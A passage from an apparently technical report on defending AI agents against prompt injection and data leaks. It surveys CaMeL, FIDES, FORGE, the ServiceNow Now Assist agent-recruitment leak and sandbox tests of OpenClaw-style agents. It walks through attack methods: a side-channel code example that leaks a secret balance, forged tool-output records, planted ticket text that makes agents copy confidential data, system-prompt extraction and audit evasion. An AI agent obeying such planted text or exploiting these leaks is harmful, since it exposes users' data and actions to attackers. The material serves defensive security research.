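CaMeL's labels cover the values that pass through its interpreter, but an outsider can still learn secret information from the program's behaviour. CaMeL's developers acknowledged such side channels, and Tallam and Miller describe three. If a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, anyone who can read the website's access log can learn the number. A program that stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition reveals whether the condition holds. The running time of a step can also reveal information about a secret if it depends on that secret.

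Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two more leaks. One involves a branch that the program doesn't take. A program to exploit it could look like this, with the account balance as the secret:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the limit, the third line sets `tmp` to False and the interpreter labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line. Because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is at or below the limit, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns which side of the limit the balance is on.

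The other leak occurs because ordinary code around the interpreter retries a program after it fails. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and each retry can reveal another. With well-chosen questions, 20 bits are enough to identify a whole-number balance below about a million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

An outside attacker can't write these programs directly, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text. The leaks matter more when the user is hostile or the model writes a careless program, and they make CaMeL's guarantee incomplete.

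### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the runtime combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read text based on both.

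Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context, and may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The first rule would block an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action once it opened an email, so FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and leaves trusted ones visible. The context then stays trusted until the model asks to see a hidden value.

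Sometimes the model has to know something about a hidden value in order to continue. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event should any recent email request a meeting, FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The agent reads the emails, and the runtime hides their text in a variable.
2. A quarantined model checks them for a meeting request and may answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer.
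4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing its contents.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. The attacker can still cause an unwanted event and choose its details, so the policy must explicitly allow this exception.

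In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them and judged that none was real. The 21 successes show that hiding text is not enough without a check before each action, because the model can still retrieve the hidden text. The tested version left out the yes-or-no restriction, so these results don't measure how well that restriction works.

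| Tasks completed without attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers much of the function that an ordinary agent loses when label checks are added, except on travel tasks. Travel was the exception because many of its tools were already safe to use in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are intended, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

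FIDES also allows some leakage by design. It tracks data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Full noninterference would cover both, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive.

### Separate sessions and delegated credentials

A support agent can still mix up two customers even if it uses a quarantined model or a fixed plan. To prevent this, the runtime has to give each customer's conversation its own context and memory. It should use the customer's login to select the memory, never anything the model writes, so that no text in the conversation can open another customer's notes.

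Separation works better here than labelling alone because of how FIDES combines reader labels. If a shared context contains notes that only Ann may read and notes that only Ben may read, nobody may read a text based on both. A label check would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from answering either customer. Separate sessions avoid mixing the notes.

Separate memories also keep a poisoned entry from spreading to other customers. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory and privileges may remain effective for longer than filtering prompts, though this is an interpretation of the literature, not a measured result.

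A delegated credential replaces the shared login. When a customer signs in, an identity service gives the runtime a short-lived token that names the customer and lists what the agent may do on their behalf. The runtime keeps the token outside the model's context and attaches it to each database call, so the database applies that customer's permissions. If somebody steers the agent into requesting another customer's orders, the database rejects the query. Hardy's capabilities would have protected the compiler at Tymshare in much the same way.

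Separate sessions and separate tokens each prevent a leak that the other allows. An agent with separate sessions but one shared login can still fetch a stranger's records into the current conversation. If the tokens are separate but the memory is shared, the agent can repeat a record that it fetched legitimately for someone else last week. The database can't block this because it receives no new request.

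Together they still don't stop a malicious email from harming the person who receives it. The agent reads the email in that person's session, with that person's token, and may use the token to delete their files. Some tasks also need data from several people. To schedule a meeting, an agent has to check several calendars, and the developer has to decide what information it may share between users, perhaps only the busy hours and not the appointment titles.

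### Forged data

Designs that separate instructions from data still let an attacker manipulate the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that contain no instruction for the agent to obey. For example, an email tool might return each message as a record with a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body field, which the sender writes. The attacker puts characters in the body that look like the end of one record and the start of another, with a forged sender. The software correctly parses this as one message from the attacker, but the model often reads it as two, one of them from the user's colleague.

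If I is the user's instruction, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, a successful attack makes

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U).

Here the agent treats the attacker's untrusted text as trusted data, rather than as instructions, as it would in ordinary prompt injection. It keeps working on the user's task but relies on false facts.

Choi and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on real products. In one attack, a product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the internal number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. A browser agent that was only summarising reviews clicked it, which bought the product. In another, a GitHub comment was written to look like advice from a project's maintainer, and coding agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran the command it recommended. The agents asked for approval first, but in their explanation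 they repeated the false claim that a maintainer had suggested the fix. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

They then added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against several defences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
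| CaMeL's two models, no policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

GPT-5.2 without any defence failed on only 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 ordinary injections. Those were fixed attacks, but the gap still shows how different the two problems are. A fixed plan barely helped against forged data because the attack can work without changing the plan. The two-model split halved the attacks' success rate, and the remaining attacks made the quarantined model extract the wrong value, as with Bob's address.

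CaMeL's normal label checks should have caught many of these. Choi and colleagues found a bug that dropped the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported it to the developers. The 23.1% therefore reflects the faulty code rather than the design. Strict tracking, which also labels anything that happens because of untrusted data, stopped every attack but cut completed tasks to 36.5%, from 86.5% with no defence.

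The random tags are a simpler fix for part of the problem. The runtime adds unpredictable characters to each field name so that an attacker can't forge a convincing field, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks. The tags don't help when the agent processes a whole list. For example, if it adds up all transactions, it still tends to include a fake one with the wrong tag.

### When one agent calls another

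A secure agent can become insecure as part of a larger system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator requested information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarised, and instructed a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

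The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the entry as untrusted data and followed their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the notification agent. An agent protected by CaMeL treats its user's request as trusted, so the notification agent's privileged model followed the instruction and added an email to its program. The data leaked even though CaMeL worked as designed in all three agents.

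Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends each request through two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values, which keep their labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to 0.0%, compared with 0.2% for separately protected agents and 12.9% without CaMeL. The flaw in separately protected agents lets an attacker take over an agent's plan, though the 0.2% rate would have reassured most teams. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was smaller for stronger models.

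### Redesigns that move a risk or add new faults

Changing an agent's structure doesn't help if the new structure has no bearing on the risk. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared two common ways of connecting tools, function calling, in which the agent's own software defines and runs the tools, and MCP, in which separate servers run them. Across 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP.

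The overall difference combines two opposite ones. Attacks on the software around the model, such as tampering with a tool's arguments, succeeded about 88% of the time against function calling but 57% against MCP. Attacks on the model itself, including prompt injection, succeeded 59% of the time against function calling and 68.28% against MCP. Moving tools to separate servers puts a boundary around their execution, but their output still reaches the same model in the same context. The exact numbers warrant some caution because Gasmi and colleagues give the success rate of simple attacks against function calling as 56% in one place and 45.3% in another, and because the overall averages depend on the mix of attacks they chose.

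A redesign also brings new code, which can have its own faults. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested an architecture in which one component proposes an action, a second approves it, a third executes it and a fourth reviews the log. Attack success fell from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7% with the full system. In two versions that differed only in whether they had an operating-system sandbox, attack success was 30.8% without it and 7.7% with it. An ordinary sandbox, which many operators could add themselves, therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the approval process. Jing partly simulated the sandbox's behaviour in the full benchmark. A rerun of 66 attacks on the real sandbox gave a similar rate, 7.6%, but the results often differed on which attacks succeeded.

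The system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Testing also exposed four faults that nobody had noticed during design review. In one, the system approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap it. Another let an attacker reuse an old approval. The repaired version ties each approval to the exact bytes of the file and accepts that approval only once.

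### Isolation as something a program states

CaMeL and FIDES each build the two-model split into the software, so a developer who wants a different split has to change the system. Garby and colleagues instead propose a very small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which developers can build the split they want. It extends the lambda calculus, a standard formal model in which programs consist of functions, with operations for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and labelling data as untrusted or secret.

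A quarantined reader then takes one line:

```
fork @("Is this email urgent? " + email)
```

The `@` sends a prompt to the model and returns its answer. The `fork` makes a temporary copy of the conversation for that prompt and discards it afterwards. The email's text never enters the main conversation, but the answer is labelled "untrusted" because the prompt contained an untrusted email. A payment tool can check that label and refuse to use the answer. If the developer decides that a yes-or-no answer about urgency is harmless, they have to mark the exception in the program with an explicit `endorse` operation. A reviewer can search the program for every `endorse` and judge each exception. Garby and colleagues find that in FIDES it is hard to tell an intended exception from a real leak in a given run.

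The proof shows that untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of trusted results, apart from its stated exceptions and what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The Lean proof checker verified it for the same interpreter that calls the model, which leaves less room for mistakes like CaMeL's unlabelled retry loop.

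On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an LLMbda agent with its checks on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning CaMeL's checks on halved its score. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proof guarantees that the labels are right, but not that a policy based on them forbids every harmful action. The results from one set of banking tasks also don't show how well the language would work with a browser or a large code repository.

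Like Hydra, the calculus supplies mechanisms and leaves the policy to programs. Adopting it is a redesign, because the developer has to rebuild the agent on a new runtime. After that, the developer can give attachments their own isolated reader, or bar untrusted values from one more tool, by editing a few lines of policy, which the runtime enforces. This is close to configuration, although it takes a programmer. As with any setting, the agent and attackers must not be able to change those lines.

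## When the operator cannot change the design

Redesigning an agent requires access to its code, and many operators have only a bought product with a settings page. If the five questions call for a redesign of such a product, its operator has five options:

1. Ask the vendor for the change.
2. Add a wrapper.
3. Remove a tool or a data source.
4. Use the agent only for low-risk tasks.
5. Do not deploy it.

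The list runs roughly from the least loss of function to the most. A vendor may refuse to make a change or take months to do it, so an operator who requests a change usually needs an option from further down the list in the meantime.

### The Now Assist leak

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents. In November 2025 The Hacker News reported that an attacker could exploit default settings to turn these agents against their users. The problem was found by Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software.

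By default, Now Assist agents could discover and recruit one another, and both available language models supported this. Publishing an agent made it discoverable, and agents published to the same chat assistant automatically joined the same team. When an agent couldn't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for another that could.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then planted text in a ticket from an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agents copied a confidential ticket's contents into it, where the low-privileged account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on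 throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

The agents were confused deputies, like the compiler at Tymshare. They ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each agent passes the identity it runs under to the next agent it calls. The access lists in ServiceNow's agent-building tool control who may start an agent, but not what the agent can do once running.

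### The recommended settings

AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person approves each action.
- Keep the property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` set to false, because setting it to true makes supervised tools run without approval.
- Put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task.
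- Monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original request, which AppOmni sells a product to do.

According to ServiceNow's documentation, an administrator can also turn off an agent's "Discoverable" option (*Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*) and choose which chat assistants may call it (*Select channels and status for an AI agent*). Role masking limits which of the calling user's roles an agent can use, so an agent that summarises tickets for an administrator need not have an administrator's powers.

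Separate teams are the strongest of AppOmni's measures because they leave a hijacked agent that reads tickets with no powerful agent to recruit. Supervised mode depends on a person reading each request, but most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Neither measure removes the risk if a single job requires reading strangers' tickets and updating records. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams only limit the damage to what the team's agents can do.

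A setting with a reassuring name may also do little against this attack. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a "kill switch" for runaway agents. By default, it reacts only after at least 25 records have each reached five firings in one observation window (125 firings in total), and then it just issues a warning. Copying one confidential ticket would not come close to that threshold.

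### Whose fault is an unsafe default?

Costello called the agents' conduct "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow agreed that the system worked as intended. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly but said it would not change the system. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, updated in April 2026, describes the company's agents as operating securely "within the boundaries you define".

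The leak is arguably the operator's misconfiguration, because customers can change all the relevant settings and the override that disables supervision is off by default. Some customers also want agents that hand work to one another without anyone building a workflow first. But an administrator who publishes two agents has not decided to connect them, and AppOmni found that users often didn't realise the product had grouped them.

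The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 helps here because it divides the work by audience.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity; set strict limits on handoffs between agents |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Build in fail-safe defaults; test with simulated attacks; log actions |
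| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Model threats; expand access in phases; isolate high-risk agents |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor agents; require approval for high-impact actions; keep privileges narrow |

The agencies also advise developers and vendors to stop agents from delegating work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a record of who granted it. By that standard, a product whose agents recruit one another by default is faulty. The guidance is only advice, though, and it appeared six months after Costello's findings. The agencies also ask both vendors and operators to configure systems to fail safely at deployment, so operators still have to check.

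The choice of control does not depend on who is responsible for the default. ServiceNow chose the default, and every customer who kept it inherited the risk. But the leak Costello demonstrated needs only a configuration-level control, because the two agents can do their jobs in separate teams.

### Asking the vendor

Only the vendor can change how a purchased agent handles untrusted text internally, and a fix in the product protects every customer. The vendor may be more likely to provide one if it considers the problem a flaw. AppOmni also found a separate vulnerability in ServiceNow's AI products, which CyberScoop reported that the company patched. ServiceNow considered the agent-discovery defaults intended and gave customers new documentation instead.

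A useful request specifies the path and the change that would block it. For example, a Now Assist customer could ask that once an agent has read a ticket, it lose any rights the ticket's author doesn't have. David C recommends this rule, which would have stopped the leak because the author couldn't read the confidential ticket.

A customer can also ask the vendor for an enforcement point, a check that runs before an agent uses a tool. The customer can't add one to a hosted product, but can configure it once the vendor has built it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a test version for the agents on GitLab's software development platform. The check sorts tools into those that read, write and delete, then looks up the rule for the user's role and the tool's category before the tool runs.

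### Adding a wrapper

Some defences work on an existing agent and others require a new one. Narisetty and colleagues compared both kinds in June 2026. Their comparison includes FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

| Defence | Works on an unmodified agent? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Yes | Routing tool calls through a proxy |
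| FORGE | Yes | Intercepting model and tool calls |
| CaMeL | No | Rewriting the agent |
| FIDES | No | Adopting its planner |
| Dual-LLM pattern | No | Rebuilding the agent |

Progent and FORGE check an agent's actions before they run, so the agent can keep its existing loop. CaMeL and FIDES also control what the planning model reads, which requires replacing the loop.

FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and of which ones may have influenced which. Its policies are in Datalog, a language for logical rules in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". This policy blocks leaks to outsiders:

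```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. `HasSecret` spreads through the graph in the same way. FORGE blocks an action that would send something outside if the action depends on both untrusted text and a secret.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, adding a FORGE policy to an agent whose prompt repeated the user's request cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, that share was 33.2%.

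The loss depends heavily on the rules. In a separate test on airline customer service, with no attacker, FORGE enforced business rules such as those on cancellations and baggage. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because FORGE returns the reason it blocked an action, which lets the agent correct its mistake.

The leak policy above would not have stopped the Now Assist leak, because the confidential text went into another ticket and never left the company. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a rule that bars an agent from sending information to anyone with a lower clearance than its own. Applied to tickets, that rule would block the copy, but it would also stop an administrator's agent from posting a harmless reply on the same user's ticket.

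### What a wrapper cannot see

For many bought products, Narisetty and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that these defences can already be fitted to existing agents, at least in prototype. FORGE doesn't change the agent's reasoning loop, but somebody still has to insert its hooks where the software calls the model and the tools. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the monitor receives accurate facts.

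Now Assist agents recruit one another and update records inside ServiceNow's platform, so a wrapper on the customer's own network would miss both steps unless ServiceNow provided a place to attach it. The customer could still filter what leaves the platform, for example by blocking email to unknown addresses at a mail gateway. That would stop the emailed leak but not the copying between tickets.

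Even a wrapper that receives every tool call can't identify which input led the model to make a given call. FORGE therefore treats each model output as dependent on everything in the context. This makes it unlikely to miss an influence, but like the fence described earlier, it also blocks actions that the untrusted text didn't affect.

Labels also fail if they are wrong from the start. Most of these systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text gets the user's authority when the user pastes it in. Checking the agent's actions also does not prevent a misleading summary.

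### Removing a tool or a data source

An operator who can't monitor an attack path may still be able to remove it. If the record-updating agent isn't available in Now Assist, an attacker can't use the text planted in the ticket to recruit it. This change is quick to make, but staff then have to update the records themselves.

The operator can also break the path at its start by removing the untrusted data source. The ticket agent could read only the fields that staff fill in, such as priority and department, and skip the free-text description. It would then categorise tickets less accurately, because the description usually contains most of the useful information. So it often makes more sense to remove the tool when the agent's job is to read, and to remove the untrusted source when its job is to act.

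GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists the agent's freedom to act without approval as a third element that operators can take away. Requiring approval preserves more function than removing a tool, but it works only for actions rare enough that people will read the requests.

### Low-risk tasks, or no deployment

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Unlike a rule written for one path, these limits protect against failures nobody has anticipated. This advice is stricter than much of the agencies' other guidance, which describes approval procedures for high-stakes actions that an organisation following the advice would never give to an agent.

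The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The classification has to cover everything the agent can reach, including other agents. When the confidential ticket leaked, the task Costello's administrator had given the agent was categorising support tickets, which looks low-risk.

If the remaining risk is too high even for a narrow task, the operator shouldn't deploy the agent. The agencies recommend considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a script that routes tickets by a drop-down menu can't follow instructions hidden in a ticket's description. It can't interpret the description either, so an operator who wants an agent mainly to process language loses the most by using a script instead.

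### Questions to ask before buying

A customer probably has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. These questions cover the weaknesses that a settings page is least likely to show:

1. What component outside the model refuses a forbidden tool call? Can the vendor demonstrate it?
2. Does that component also check the arguments the model writes?
3. Whose rights does the agent use after it reads text written by someone else?
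4. Can agents call one another, and is this on by default?
5. Can the customer attach its own check before a tool runs?
6. Which sandboxing measures and outside security tests has the vendor published?
7. Who can change the safety settings, and do updates preserve them?
8. Do the logs record who started each action and what the agent had read?

The first two address faults that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists as common. In one, developers rely on the agent's reasoning alone to stop it from using tools it isn't permitted to use. In the other, they check what users enter but assume that the arguments the model passes to tools are well formed.

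Buyers often can't answer the sixth question from public information. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found nothing published on sandboxing, safety evaluations or third-party testing for ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow may have done this work privately, so buyers should ask to see the results.

### Recording a temporary setting

An operator waiting for a vendor's fix often relies on a setting that was meant to last a few weeks. Without a record, the setting may stay for years after anyone remembers its purpose, or a new administrator may remove it because it seems pointless. The agencies recommend assigning ownership of risks, limiting access to the time needed and auditing privilege changes, but they don't prescribe a form. A record for Now Assist could look like this:

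| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text in a ticket leads agents to copy confidential tickets |
| Temporary setting | Ticket agent alone in its team; record-updating agent not discoverable |
| Risk that remains | The ticket agent's summary may mislead staff |
| Owner | Head of IT support, who has authority to switch the agent off |
| Start and end | 7 December 2026 to 8 March 2027 |
| Permanent fix | Vendor limits agents to the rights of the ticket's author |
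| At the end date | The agent stops unless the owner approves a new record |

The owner should be a named person in the operator's organisation, because a vendor doesn't bear the loss if the setting fails. That person needs the authority to stop the agent, or they can't enforce the end date.

A setting that loosens control, such as extra access for a migration, should expire automatically at its end date. If the setting restricts the agent, the agent should stop on that date and the restriction should stay in place, because letting it expire would bring back the risk on a date chosen months earlier. Until then, a scheduled job can compare the live settings with the record and alert the owner if they differ, especially after a vendor update.

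## Testing whether a control holds: results from four agents

A setting can match the operator's record and still fail to block the action it is meant to prevent. The way to test it is to attempt that action and check what happened on the machine. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues did this with sixteen attacks on the four agents whose designs they had compared: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw.

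### Agents compared with operating systems

They chose the attacks by treating an agent as a kind of operating system. An operating system has to stay secure even when its users make mistakes or fall for a trick. An agent's runtime, they argue, should likewise stay secure when an attacker controls the model's output. Their comparison pairs the parts like this:

| Agent | Operating system |
|---|---|
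| Language model | User, whom the system does not trust |
| Runtime | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls (the requests a program can make to the kernel) |
| Skills (add-ons that describe a task and may include code) | Programs |
| Context | Memory |
| Files | Disk storage |
| Gateway | Network connection |
| Timed jobs | Scheduler |

Agents lack two safeguards that operating systems have. An operating system gives each running program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels, whereas an agent's tools all share one context. An operating system also routes almost every file read through a single system call, so it has one place to check permissions. An agent may read the same file through any of several tools or shell commands.

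A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute anything stored there, but a model's context has no such barrier. Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing and network filtering transfer readily to agents, but that separating data from instructions requires checks outside the model.

### How the tests worked

Pirch and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine, which they reset to a clean snapshot before every run. They used the recommended settings and an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. In eleven scenarios the attacker was a person with permission to message the agent, and in the other five the attack came through a skill. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials.

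The tests used a monitor in the operating system, rather than the agent's own account, to establish what the agent had done. The monitor recorded events such as file writes and network connections as they happened, because an agent might undo an effect before anyone looked. It also followed the processes and containers that the agent started, which a monitor attached only to the main process would have missed.

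| Successful attacks, out of those that applied | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
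| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents: reading another user's data and sending messages to people outside the conversation. The totals don't rank the agents well, because stealing credentials counts the same as listing a user's contacts. IronClaw also avoided four attacks because it lacked the feature they targeted.

Three of the products do clearly better in the sandboxing row, partly because of the test set-up. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but Pirch and colleagues switched it on because its documentation recommends that. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional sandbox that is also off by default, and they left that one off. The row therefore shows what a sandbox does, but it is little evidence of how OpenClaw would perform with its own sandbox running.

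NemoClaw puts a sandbox around the whole OpenClaw agent. The sandbox blocked four of the five sandboxing attacks and the attempt to fetch an arbitrary web page. Other users' conversations, the memory files and the logs were inside the sandbox with the agent, and every attack on them worked. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains that NemoClaw's design limits the damage from a malicious skill but does not separate instructions from data or track data between tool calls.

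### Sorting the failures

Pirch and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with stricter settings, so the last column below is an inference from their results and the products' documentation.

| What the attacker achieved | Where | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials, altering the agent's code or settings | OpenClaw | A setting: turn on the sandbox |
| Fetching an arbitrary web page | OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot | A setting if the agent can do without open web access or has a full network filter; otherwise a firewall |
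| Running commands from an untrusted file, or newly downloaded code | OpenClaw, Nanobot, NemoClaw | A setting if the task needs no shell; otherwise a missing mechanism |
| Reading another user's data | All four | A missing mechanism: separate storage for each user |
| Reading another skill's data, rewriting memory | OpenClaw, Nanobot, NemoClaw | A missing mechanism: separate permissions for each skill |
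| Altering the logs | OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw | A missing mechanism: storage the agent can only add to |
| Messaging uninvolved people | All four | A missing mechanism in May; now a setting in OpenClaw |
| Changing the configuration | IronClaw | Correcting a mistake in the sandbox |
| Extracting the system prompt | NemoClaw | Correcting a mistake in the sandbox |
| Evading the security audit | OpenClaw, NemoClaw | Correcting the audit's code |

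Nanobot provides the best evidence for the first row, since all five sandboxing attacks failed once its sandbox was on. OpenClaw's sandbox, when enabled, should block most of the same attacks because it gives tools no network access by default, hides the agent's workspace and withholds the host's environment variables.

Pirch and colleagues found no protection against unauthorised messages in any of the agents, but within weeks OpenClaw had added a configuration-level control. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a beta release that month let an operator confine one agent's messages to the current conversation without changing the policy for the whole bot. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Security* states that agents with the message tool can send messages across conversations and chat services unless the operator restricts them.

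People disagree about whether reading another user's data is a flaw. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* limits each gateway to one person or a team whose members trust each other, and lists complaints about hostile users on a shared gateway among its "not vulnerabilities by design". A setting can give each sender a separate conversation, but it only separates what enters the context. An agent with file or session tools may still reach the stored transcripts. The operator could deny those tools too, but then the agent couldn't work with files.

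OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for users who don't trust one another, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. This is an architectural control, though unusually, the operator can build it without the vendor. Pirch and colleagues are still right to count this as a failure, because many people will connect a shared agent to a group of colleagues or customers without reading OpenClaw's trust model.

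Coding errors fit neither class. The mechanism exists, the operator has set it correctly, and the code does the wrong thing, so the remedy is a patch. Pirch and colleagues attribute the IronClaw configuration change and the NemoClaw prompt leak to minor mistakes in otherwise effective sandboxes. OpenClaw's audit searched skills for a dangerous kind of call but recognised only one way of writing it. (An appendix describes the audit attack differently, as deleting the audit log, which would put it with the other log failures.)

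OpenClaw had another error of this kind at the time. In OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, the entry *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a gap in the check meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The check used a manually maintained list of forbidden settings, and developers added new settings to the product without adding them to the list. As a result, a hijacked agent with access to the owner's configuration tool could save unsafe changes that survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23, released shortly after the version in the study, replaced the list with a short one of settings the agent may change. The patch covers only that tool, so an agent with an unsandboxed shell may still be able to edit the configuration file directly.

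### How much depended on the model

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results much better than the OpenClaw results.

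The count of five is probably too low because, to save money, the researchers did not rework the failed OpenClaw attacks for the new model. GPT-5.5 also sometimes completed most of an attack. On IronClaw, it retrieved another user's secret but gave the attacker only a redacted copy.

The sandboxing attacks show why the choice of model matters when testing a control. With GPT-5.5, all five attacks failed on OpenClaw, which was running without a sandbox, so the model's behaviour must have stopped them. Four of the five failed on IronClaw, which has a sandbox. A tester who used only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that OpenClaw protected its configuration better than IronClaw did. Tests with the more obedient Qwen model revealed the difference between the two agents because Qwen attempted what the attacker asked.

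Three trials are also a small sample when the outcome depends on the model. An attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing all three independent trials, so three failures can't rule out an attack that works more often than not. Three failures are much better evidence that a control holds when the control is a sandbox that refuses every write to a file, because the refusal doesn't vary.

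A larger study from June reached a similar result about models. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences and fewer features. These are the shares of tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
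|---|---|---|---|
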